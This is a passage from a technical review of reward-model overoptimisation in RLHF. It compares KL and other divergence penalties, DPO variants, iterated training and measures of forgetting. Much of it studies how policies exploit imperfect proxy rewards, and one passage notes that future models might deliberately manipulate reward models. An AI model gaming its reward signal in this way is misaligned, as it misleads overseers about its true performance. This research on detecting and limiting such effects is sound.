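Developers often collect new preferences after a round of RL, train a new reward model on them and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to predict the benefit. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round and that √KL adds up, so that k rounds of length d/k cover a distance d. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

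gold reward = d(a − b log d + b log k).

The last term is the benefit of splitting the same distance into k rounds. Taken literally, the formula predicts that four rounds would put the peak four times as far out in √KL, or sixteen times in KL, and make it four times as high. They expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

They based the assumption that √KL adds up across rounds on their PPO runs, in which KL grew with the square of the number of steps, so √KL grew at a steady rate. Distance from the starting point grows in the same way for a person walking in a straight line, but √KL need not add up when training changes direction. Suppose each of four rounds moves the policy by 1 nat. If √KL adds up, the final policy is 16 nats from the reference model. If each round instead changes a separate and independent feature of the responses, such as the greeting in one round and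 the sign-off in the next, the KLs add up and the total is 4 nats. The total can also exceed 16 nats, because √KL violates the triangle inequality.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a much smaller policy and proxies. In their most successful version, every round restarted from the original policy, and each new proxy was trained on all the preferences collected so far. The gold reward at a given KL rose from round to round, with little further gain after the third. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive. The coefficients a and b evidently changed between rounds because the proxies improved.

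Policies that continued from the previous round did worse. They began each new round far from the original policy, and those that had badly over-optimised did not recover. In one version, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This is not a direct test of the formula, which assumes that the rounds share the distance equally. Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round, enough for a policy to pass its peak, and did not test whether √KL adds up across rounds.

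### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether direct alignment methods such as DPO also over-optimise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

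Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with weak penalties often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' RL curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, which has essentially the same shape as their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The results therefore support the square-root scale, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better.

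Model size mattered more in direct alignment than in RL. At the same penalty strengths, the smallest policy reached much higher KLs than the larger ones and over-optimised almost immediately. This is probably because the policy serves as its own reward model in direct alignment, so a smaller policy is also a weaker reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues also show how these methods can move a policy for no benefit. Suppose the data contain two responses, each preferred to the other once. DPO's loss depends only on their relative probabilities. Training can therefore move nearly all the probability to a third response that isn't in the data, which greatly increases KL without changing the loss.

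Researchers still compare methods by how well they perform for a given KL. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) plots win rate against KL for several offline losses, and *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes over-optimisation as wasteful use of a KL budget. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues compared online training, in which a policy learns from its own new responses, with offline training on a fixed set of responses. They used the same loss for both and judged the results with a "golden" preference model. At equal KL, online training generally did better on all four datasets.

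Gao and colleagues' objection could apply to that comparison, since offline training may increase KL more through changes that don't matter. Tang and colleagues also found that online training reached a higher peak on every dataset. This is the safer of their two findings, because the height of a peak doesn't depend on what is on the horizontal axis.

### How much KL a set of comparisons can support

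A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

In their mathematical model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a share p of the responses relevant, and the policy must choose among these with only the M comparisons to guide it. Its gain has two limits. One is the σ√(2K) bound on what a KL budget can buy. The other comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response,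 so choosing one of the others yields only an average reward. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best of about 2pM normal draws. Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to this limit. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking when the labels are exact. When K and M are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy.

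The budget K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, whose KL is about log n − 1, n can therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds log 500, or 6.2 nats, to the budget. If p is 1, the same increase raises the limit on the reward gain by only 37%. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule describes how the budget should grow but doesn't give its value in nats.

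The theory doesn't explain why the true reward falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward, although the gain levels off. The decline seen in experiments must therefore come from trained reward models falling short of that ideal.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt, and varied the number of pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n at many values of n, up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward. They fitted curves to these peaks as a function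 of M.

They repeated the test with the exponential tilt instead of best-of-n, approximating it by reweighting the same 8,192 responses. The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak reward that a curve in √log M accounts for.

| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
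| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

With exact labels, √log M accounts for 97 to 99% of the variation. With noisy labels, about a third of which were reversed, it accounts for about 95 or 96%. Curves in √M and in M fitted far worse, with R² of 0.80 and 0.57 for the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n. A curve in log M is harder to rule out. For the smallest proxy, it fitted almost as well as √log M with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones, although statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M. If they meet at both ends, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise.

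Best-of-n and the tilt gave almost identical fits. Because the tilt is the policy that maximises the KL-penalised RL objective, this is weak evidence that the extra KL Gao and colleagues saw in RL comes from the training process and not from the objective. It is weak because both methods here only reselect from the reference model's own responses and neither trains a policy. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, so they don't test the √K half of the formula or show that the KL at the peak grows like log M.

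A KL budget of log M nats would be a poor guide for PPO. In the first round run by Wolf and colleagues, the proxy learned from preferences on 1,000 instructions, which gives a budget of 6.9 nats, but the policies' gold reward turned negative only beyond about 200 nats.

### What a synthetic judge misses

A gold model does not always judge answers as a person would. In the riddle example, it scored the answer about potholes above "A sponge". The gold and proxy models are both language models, and they may share mistakes that comparing them cannot reveal. In the published version of their paper, Gao and colleagues add that the design gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Their largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, while the largest used by Aouad and colleagues had about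 one-seventeenth as many.

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the rise and fall with human judges, so it is not an artefact of synthetic ones. The exact formulas have much less support. They come from experiments with PPO, best-of-n and a few offline losses, using models too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once models can do that.

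### Other measures on the axis

Nobody appears to have published a plot of true reward against Jensen-Shannon divergence, total variation or chi-squared. The closest is Rafailov and colleagues' plot of win rate against an estimate of √KL(π_ref || π), the square root of the forward KL. Win rate rises and then falls, as it does in their plot against reverse KL. Both KLs increase during training, so the similarity doesn't show which tracks over-optimisation better. Chi-squared has so far been used in training objectives. Huang and colleagues use it as a penalty, and Liu and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the reference model's.

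Other researchers measure over-optimisation directly from the rewards. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns models for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training. The correlation stays near 1 when the proxy is reliable and falls towards zero or below with over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues compare the full distributions of proxy and true rewards, and find that they diverge again at high KL even when their averages stay close. Both methods need the true reward, so they can be used to check measures such as KL but can't replace them in ordinary training.

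Testing a new measure on best-of-n alone would be uninformative. The usual formulas for KL, JS, total variation and chi-squared all depend only on n and rise with it, so changing the measure stretches or squeezes the axis but leaves the peak at the same n. A more informative test would plot RL and best-of-n together against each measure and see which brings the two curves closest. Measures on whole responses would work poorly in this test. JS and total variation saturate, and chi-squared for a PPO policy 100 nats from its reference model would be at least e¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 10⁴³, which is far too large to estimate from samples. Averages of token-level divergences would avoid both problems, and researchers could compute them from saved checkpoints of existing runs.

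## Experiments that swap the penalty used in training

JS and chi-squared have rarely been used to measure over-optimisation, but several groups have used them as training penalties. Most of these experiments replace reverse KL with another f-divergence and compare the quality and variety of the trained models' responses. The results depend heavily on the strength of each penalty, and many of the comparisons don't control for it.

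### From a divergence to a training loss

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β D_f(π || π_ref), and write z for a response's density ratio. Moving a little probability from one response to another changes the average reward in proportion to the difference between their rewards. It changes the penalty in proportion to β times the difference between their values of f′(z), the slope of f. At the best policy no such move helps, so the two changes must be equal for every pair of responses. This means that

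r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant,

where the constant is the same for all responses to a prompt.

Wang and colleagues used this formula to generalise DPO to other divergences, a method they call f-DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an annotator prefers response y_w to response y_l is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The constants cancel, which leaves the loss

−log σ(β f′(z_w) − β f′(z_l)).

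The table compares the slopes. Its last two columns show how much higher or lower a response's reward must be than that of a response whose probability doesn't change, for the best policy to make it ten times more or less likely. JS is at twice its usual scale, as in Wang and colleagues' work, and the last row is the penalty χPO is based on.

| Penalty | β f′(z), without constants | Ten times likelier | Ten times rarer |
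|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | β log z | 2.3β above | 2.3β below |
| Forward KL | −β/z | 0.9β above | 9β below |
| JS (doubled) | β log [2z/(1 + z)] | 0.6β above | 1.7β below |
| Chi-squared plus KL | β (z + log z) | 11.3β above | 3.2β below |

Forward KL penalizes the policy lightly for promoting a response and heavily for dropping one, while chi-squared plus KL does the opposite. At the same β, JS penalizes both changes less than reverse KL does.

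The formula requires a slope that falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero, so that the best policy never reduces a response's probability to zero. Chi-squared on its own fails this condition. Total variation fails too, because its slope takes only two values and so doesn't determine z.

DPO only needs to calculate rewards from a policy. Calculating the policy from the rewards is harder, because it requires finding the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* that the best policy under a Jensen-Shannon (JS) penalty has no general closed form, so finding it takes a numerical search.

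### The early record

The early comparisons, published between 2023 and 2025, mostly used human preference data and models that are small by current standards. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, then generated 25 responses to each test prompt. The diversity column shows the share of two-word sequences that were distinct.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Diversity |
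|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| JS | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence (α = 0.5) | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

The α-divergences range from reverse KL to forward KL. Accuracy appears to be the share of test pairs in which the model's implied reward favours the preferred response, so guessing would score 50%. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL beat JS by a single pair. The diversity advantage of JS also depends on the sampling temperature. At a higher temperature, which makes the output more random, reverse KL produced a larger share of distinct two-word sequences (0.657 against 0.644).

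Forward KL clearly gave more variety and less accuracy. But a larger β under reverse KL would probably do the same, since it keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The table therefore doesn't show whether forward KL gives more variety at a given accuracy. The ranking also depended on the judge. When GPT-4 compared answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the JS model did better than the reverse-KL model.

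Wang and colleagues also studied calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. They prove that fine-tuning can raise the expected calibration error by at most 2√(2 KL), or 4√(2 JS) with JS at its usual scale. The KL bound reaches 1, the largest possible error, at 0.125 nats, so it doesn't constrain the error of policies that have moved further. In their experiments, calibration error grew during training under every penalty, and a larger β slowed the growth.

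#### Why forward KL and JS destabilised PPO

PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward of each sampled token. Let t be the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. Averaging −log t over the policy's samples gives reverse KL, and averaging t log t gives forward KL. If fine-tuning has made a sampled token 100 times less likely, the reverse-KL term is −4.6, the forward-KL term is 461, and the doubled JS term is 64. Wang and colleagues attribute the instability to these large values, which make it hard for PPO to learn to predict future rewards.

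Subtracting the penalty from the reward can also push the update in the wrong direction. PPO treats the reward as a fixed number and makes low-reward tokens less likely, so a large forward-KL term makes a token that is already too rare even rarer. The true gradient of forward KL has a second part, from the change in t itself, which outweighs this effect and reverses it. For reverse KL, the second part averages to zero, so subtracting the penalty from the reward is correct. Wang and colleagues instead optimised the penalty as a separate term in the loss, which worked better than including it in the reward for JS, forward KL and the α-divergences.

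#### JS in PPO with low-rank adapters

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, did put JS in the reward. They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO, using low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices that are trained while the original weights stay frozen. The adapters held about 0.2% as many parameters as the full model. Automated judges compared the responses with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. With a coefficient of 0.02 for every penalty, the average win rates over three runs were:

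| Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| KL, standard estimate | 46.7% |
| KL, negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| No penalty | 48.2% |
| KL, an estimate that is never negative | 49.0% |
| JS | 49.8% |

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) penalty did best, but its lead over the standard KL estimate was only slightly larger than the 2.3-percentage-point gap between two estimates of the same KL. The JS penalty was also much weaker. For a token that had become ten times more likely, it subtracted 0.006 from the reward, compared with 0.046 for KL. It subtracted the same 0.006 for a token that had become ten times less likely, which pushes the policy further from the reference model.

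A weak penalty might therefore explain part of the improvement, especially since removing the penalty also beat standard KL. But a weak penalty doesn't obviously explain why JS beat training without a penalty by 1.6 points, although that is only about 13 of the 805 instructions. In a separate test of factual accuracy, 38.2% of the facts in the JS model's biographies were correct, compared with 39.4% for the KL model.

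#### f-PO and χPO

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, kept the exponential tilt, the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty, as the target and instead varied the divergence used to fit the policy to it. A perfectly flexible model would reach the same policy under every variant, so the choice matters only because real models and training fall short of the target.

Han and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the results with the preferred summaries in the dataset. f-PO won 61.5% of comparisons, against 30.5% for DPO and 55.0% for EXO, an earlier method that averages over the policy instead of the target. On Anthropic's dialogues the figures were 56.0%, 37.0% and 51.0%. The best variant used an α-divergence with α tuned for performance, which gave it an advantage over divergences with no adjustable setting. Their larger tests, on models with 7 and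 8 billion parameters, used a version of the loss that leaves out the reference model, so those results are weak evidence about which penalty on movement is best.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues, whose guarantees for the chi-squared penalty cover errors from limited data, tested χPO against DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. χPO's win rate held up better when β was small or training ran for longer, the conditions in which DPO over-optimised most. However, the two penalties differ in strength at the same β. If z is the density ratio, the slope of χPO's penalty, z + log z, rises twice as fast as DPO's log z near z = 1, and the difference is greater at larger ratios. The test supports χPO as less prone to over-optimisation at a given setting, but it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength.

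### A two-action example

Zhu and colleagues use a simple example to argue that KL can be too conservative. A reference policy picks one action 98% of the time and a better one, whose reward is 0.6 higher, 2% of the time. The best policy under a KL penalty picks the better action 6.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% under a JS penalty.

Both figures are for a coefficient of 0.5, with JS at its usual scale. Near the reference policy, JS is only about a quarter of KL, so the JS penalty is about four times weaker there when the coefficients are equal. The table shows the effect of lowering KL's coefficient.

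| Penalty | Coefficient | Probability of better action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS | 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.543 |
| KL | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| KL | 0.125 | 0.713 | 0.428 |
| KL | 0.0976 | 0.905 | 0.543 |

Scaling the penalties to match for small moves closes about three-quarters of the gap, and a slightly lower KL coefficient closes the rest. With only two actions, the average reward determines the policy, so any penalty that reaches an average of 0.543 must give the better action a probability of 0.905. The example shows that the coefficients aren't interchangeable, but it can't show that JS leads to a better policy.

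A second example from Zhu and colleagues has three actions, enough for the choice of penalty to make a real difference. The reference probabilities are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the true rewards are 1, 0.95 and −6, but a faulty estimate puts the third reward at 2. The best policy picks this bad action with probability 0.072 under KL and 0.036 under Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of KL in both directions.

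The symmetric Jeffreys penalty is stronger here because Jeffreys divergence is about twice KL when the policy is close to the reference. Doubling the KL coefficient from 0.5 to 1 lowers the probability of the bad action to 0.027, below the 0.036 under the Jeffreys penalty. A KL coefficient of about 0.78 gives the same average estimated reward as the Jeffreys penalty and the same probability of the bad action.

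Zhu and colleagues also report strong results on simulated robot control. Their algorithm approximates a symmetric penalty with the first term of a series, the chi-squared divergence, so those experiments don't test an exact JS penalty either.

### Why comparisons need matched reward or movement

The two-action result extends to any task with a right-or-wrong reward, however many responses there are. By the formula, responses with the same reward have the same density ratio under the best policy, so all correct responses share one ratio and all incorrect responses share another. The policy's accuracy determines both ratios. For a single prompt, the best policies under reverse KL, forward KL and JS are therefore identical whenever their accuracies are equal. Each keeps the reference model's proportions among correct responses.

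*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related argument for KL in both directions. It splits the KL into one part for the change in accuracy and two for changes within the correct and incorrect responses. The last two are zero when the relative probabilities within each group stay the same. The paper also proves that the best policy under either penalty falls short of full accuracy.

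How far the best policy falls short of always being right depends on the direction of the KL. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.1, the best policy is wrong about 0.02% of the time under reverse KL and 7.8% of the time under forward KL. The two KLs are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference model, so matching the penalties there doesn't match them when the policy moves far. Raising β to about 0.26 under reverse KL gives the same policy as forward KL at 0.1.

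A fair comparison should therefore try several strengths of each penalty and compare policies that have equal reward or have moved equally far from the reference model. The results can still differ because one β applies to many prompts, so penalties may divide the gains differently between easy and hard prompts. When rewards have more than two levels, the best policies can also differ, though KL and chi-squared gave similar policies in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Real training also may not reach the best policy.

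Two of the early studies come close to this standard. Sun and colleagues plotted win rate against measured KL for checkpoints trained with several penalties. Win rates rose with KL, peaked at roughly 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, and then fell. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and plotted reward against entropy for each divergence. Reverse KL produced the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with JS in between. Neither study varied the strength of every penalty it compared. Sun and colleagues used one coefficient, and Wang and colleagues' f-DPO runs on this task all used a β of 0.1.

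### Diversity in RL with checkable rewards

More recent work concerns reasoning models trained with checkable rewards. Researchers measure these models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Training often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k, because the model repeats a few solutions and loses others. This loss of variety is called diversity collapse.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame reverse KL for much of the forgetting that happens during fine-tuning. In their experiments, models trained with reverse KL or no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Their alternative, DPH-RL, first samples the original model several times on each problem and separates the problems it nearly always solves from the rest. On the harder problems, the model trains on reward with no penalty. On the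 easy problems, there is no reward, and the loss is forward KL or JS from the original model, estimated from stored correct responses.

Li and colleagues tested DPH-RL on maths and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On both pass@1 and pass@k, it beat GRPO, a common RL algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. It also largely prevented forgetting on other tasks. Sampling from the original model avoids the wrong-direction problem in PPO, because the responses in the average no longer depend on the policy.

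However, DPH-RL changes more than the divergence. It also stops rewarding the model on problems it has mastered and instead trains it on old correct answers. Either change might preserve variety by itself. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives evidence that dropping mastered problems can do so. Once a model can solve a problem, further updates add little to pass@k for large k, but they keep concentrating probability on the solutions it happens to sample. Training only on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, without changing the divergence.

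#### How reverse KL fails in practice

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the reverse KL penalty more directly in *ARMOR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score on a 2024 maths competition peaked, made that checkpoint the reference model, and continued training with different penalty coefficients. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the later decline in score. A coefficient of 1 prevented the decline but also stopped further improvement. Larger coefficients greatly reduced the measured reverse KL but had much less effect on forward KL, which suggests that the policy was still losing solutions the reference model would give.

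This is consistent with the result that the best policy keeps all correct responses in proportion. Training estimates reverse KL from the policy's own samples, which rarely include a solution the policy has nearly stopped giving, so the penalty provides almost no signal to restore it. A forward-KL penalty can be estimated from the reference model's samples, which still include such solutions. Huang, Wu and colleagues applied the same idea without a penalty and prevented the decline by adding one correct response from the reference model to each group of training samples.

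#### Direct tests of forward and reverse KL

The few experiments that directly swap the penalty have conflicting results, partly because they compare the policy with different things. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Reverse KL did better than forward KL, probably because forward KL kept the policy more random than was useful for maths.

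*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that forward KL gave steadier training but lower final performance. Its penalty measured movement from the policy that had generated the latest samples, not from the reference model. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked much better than reverse KL, which made the policy imitate its target too closely. That target was a rough distribution built from the current policy to protect promising rare tokens. Of the tests in this section, only the first bears directly on penalties towards a reference model, and it covers one small model.

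#### Forward KL doesn't rule out collapse

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward. On this view, a KL penalty only counteracts the collapse and needs careful tuning to prevent it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that common outcomes lose their advantage.

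Forward KL doesn't remove the pressure either. Under its optimal policy, a strategy whose reward is g below the best one's has a density ratio below β/g, so when g is large compared with β, nearly all the probability goes to the best strategy.

Suppose a reference model uses two strategies equally often. One always succeeds and the other succeeds half the time, so g is 0.5. Under forward KL with β at 0.01, the weaker strategy's share falls from 50% to about 1%. Under reverse KL with the same β, it falls to about 2 in 10²². Forward KL therefore greatly weakens the collapse but does not prevent it. The difference can matter for pass@k because a strategy with a 1% share still appears at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time.

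### Sensitivity to errors in the reward

The choice of divergence also affects how strongly a policy reacts to a mistaken reward. Wu and colleagues analyse a learner that repeatedly chooses responses, receives preferences between them and updates its reward estimate. Its regret is the amount by which its reward minus penalty falls short of the best policy's, summed over T rounds. For every f-divergence that satisfies the conditions for the slope formula, they give an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than log T.

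The limit depends on the divergence through a constant, the largest value of 1/(z f″(z)), where f″ is the curvature of f. The expression 1/(z f″(z)) gives the percentage change in a response's probability for a small error in its reward, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a response is already ten times as likely as under the reference model, and its reward is too high by 0.01β. Its probability rises by 1% under reverse KL, about 10% under forward KL, 11% under JS at twice its usual scale, and only 0.05% under Wu and colleagues' mixture of chi-squared and KL. Forward KL and JS thus make a policy more sensitive to reward errors on the responses whose probabilities have risen most.

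Wu and colleagues checked their theory in a small simulation with ten possible actions and no language model. The chi-squared mixture and Jeffreys divergence both gave smaller shortfalls than KL. But each shortfall includes that divergence's own penalty, so the simulation doesn't compare the rewards the policies earned. Also, at equal β and for small moves from the reference, the chi-squared mixture's penalty is three times as strong as KL's, and Jeffreys divergence's is twice as strong. A stronger penalty by itself makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the reward.

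## Which measure best predicts what a model forgets

Researchers can compare the measures directly, without relying on a reward model, by testing how well each one predicts the accuracy that fine-tuned models lose on their old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues appear to have run the only such comparison that covers most of the measures.

### The contest on a small network

Comparing the measures required far more training runs than were feasible with language models, so the experiments used a three-layer network that classifies images. In one task, ParityMNIST, the network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Many different policies can therefore be equally accurate, just as language models can phrase a right answer in many ways. In the other task, FashionMNIST, the network identifies items of clothing.

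They first trained the network on 500 images each from ParityMNIST and FashionMNIST, drawing each ParityMNIST label at random from the digits with the correct parity. They then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured forgetting as the drop in FashionMNIST accuracy. Some runs used RL, with or without a KL penalty. Others used supervised training on arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Each method produced about 500 models, including checkpoints saved during training.

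A separate quadratic curve was fitted to predict forgetting from each measure, and its R² was calculated. The output measures were computed on images from the new task.

| Measure | What it compares | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Output probabilities | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | Output probabilities | 0.93 |
| Total variation (TV) | Output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance | Output probabilities | 0.56 |
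| Fisher-weighted L2 distance | Weights, scaled by their effect on old-task outputs | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm | Weights, by the most their change can stretch an input | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute changes (L1) | Weights | 0.34 |
| L2 distance | Activations | 0.55 |
| L1 distance | Activations | 0.52 |

Forward KL won, but reverse KL came close. The contest did not include Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS), chi-squared or the largest density ratio.

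The design may have favoured forward KL. The starting network learned to spread its answers evenly over five correct digits, and training it on arbitrary labels can make it give only one. The table below shows how each measure changes as the other four digits become rarer.

| Probability of each of the other four digits | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.08 | 1.39 | 0.346 | 0.760 |
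| 0.1% | 3.92 | 1.58 | 0.411 | 0.796 |
| 0 | ∞ | 1.61 | 0.423 | 0.800 |

Forward KL keeps growing late in training while the others level off, which gives it an advantage if forgetting also continues. At 1%, JS has reached 82% of its limit, reverse KL 86% and TV 95%. Since the figures for JS and reverse KL are close, JS might have predicted forgetting about as well as reverse KL, but nobody appears to have checked.

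R² also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A quadratic fit would give different R² values for KL and its square root, even though both put the models in the same order. TV's lower R² may come partly from the choice of curve. A rank correlation would avoid this problem because it uses only the order of the models.

Changes in weights and activations predicted forgetting poorly. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, while some small ones did. Activation changes of the same size could go with different amounts of forgetting, depending on whether the model was trained with RL or supervised learning. Shenfeld and colleagues also examined the idea that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. They found that the apparent sparsity came from a low-precision number format, which rounds away small updates. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance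 stayed the same.

They then tested whether moving the network less would reduce forgetting. They trained it on "oracle" labels, sampled from the correct digits in proportion to the probabilities the starting network gave them. These labels define the fully accurate policy closest to the starting network. Supervised training on them caused less forgetting than RL did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose the target policy. It doesn't favour forward KL over the other measures, though, since the same policy also has the lowest reverse KL and JS divergence of any fully accurate policy.

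### The evidence from language models

For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues reported a fit only for forward KL, with an R² of 0.71. They compared RL with supervised training on a 3-billion-parameter model. At similar accuracy on the new task, RL left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised training lowered them substantially.

They attribute the lower R² to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, noting that the errors of the fit average zero. But this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it doesn't rule out other causes. The R² of 0.71 also doesn't show that forward KL is the best predictor in language models without figures for the rival measures.

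### Why on-policy RL stays close to the start

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to on-policy data, meaning responses written by the current version of the model being trained. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 3% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. RL can make the model always right by raising both methods in proportion, to 91% and 9%, which gives a reverse KL of log(1/0.33), or 1.1 nats. Supervised training on a textbook that uses only method B also makes the model always right, but gives a reverse KL of log(1/0.03), or 3.5 nats.

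A test of this explanation compared four training methods on chemistry questions. Two were on-policy, meaning the model learned from its own responses, and one of these used only correct responses. The other two used fixed responses, and one of these included incorrect examples. The models trained on-policy forgot less and had a smaller KL divergence from the reference model, so the source of the responses mattered more than whether training included incorrect ones.

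Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully accurate policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model. Besides the exponential-family model mentioned earlier, the theorem assumes a finite set of responses, all of which the model can give, and training steps that are exact or whose errors have a finite sum. It concerns reverse KL, although forward KL was the better predictor of forgetting. The theorem helps to explain why RL stays close to its starting point, but not why staying close preserves old abilities, and they say they have no mechanistic account of that.

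In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also conclude that on-policy data is the main reason RL forgets less. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Models also forgot much less in supervised training when they wrote new training responses at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts).

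Some of the theory compares forward and reverse KL in a different sense, as distances to a training target. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, consider a model that gives old behaviour with probability β and new behaviour otherwise. If the two kinds of behaviour don't overlap, the forward KL from new-task data to the model is

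log [1/(1 − β)] + a term that doesn't depend on β.

The loss for supervised training on new data alone is lowest when β, the model's share of old behaviour, is zero, so this training removes the old behaviour. Minimising the reverse KL to a target that keeps a share α of the old behaviour gives β = α instead. The results differ partly because only the second target includes old behaviour. They don't show which direction of KL from the reference model better predicts forgetting.

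### Weaker correlations in other experiments

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting, so a straight-line fit has an R² of about 0.27. The table lists the 18 models used to calculate this correlation, with the average drop in accuracy on other tasks in percentage points. "Self-written" means supervised training on correct responses from the starting model, and "external" means training on responses from a larger model.

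| Model and training task | Self-written: KL / drop | External: KL / drop | RL: KL / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
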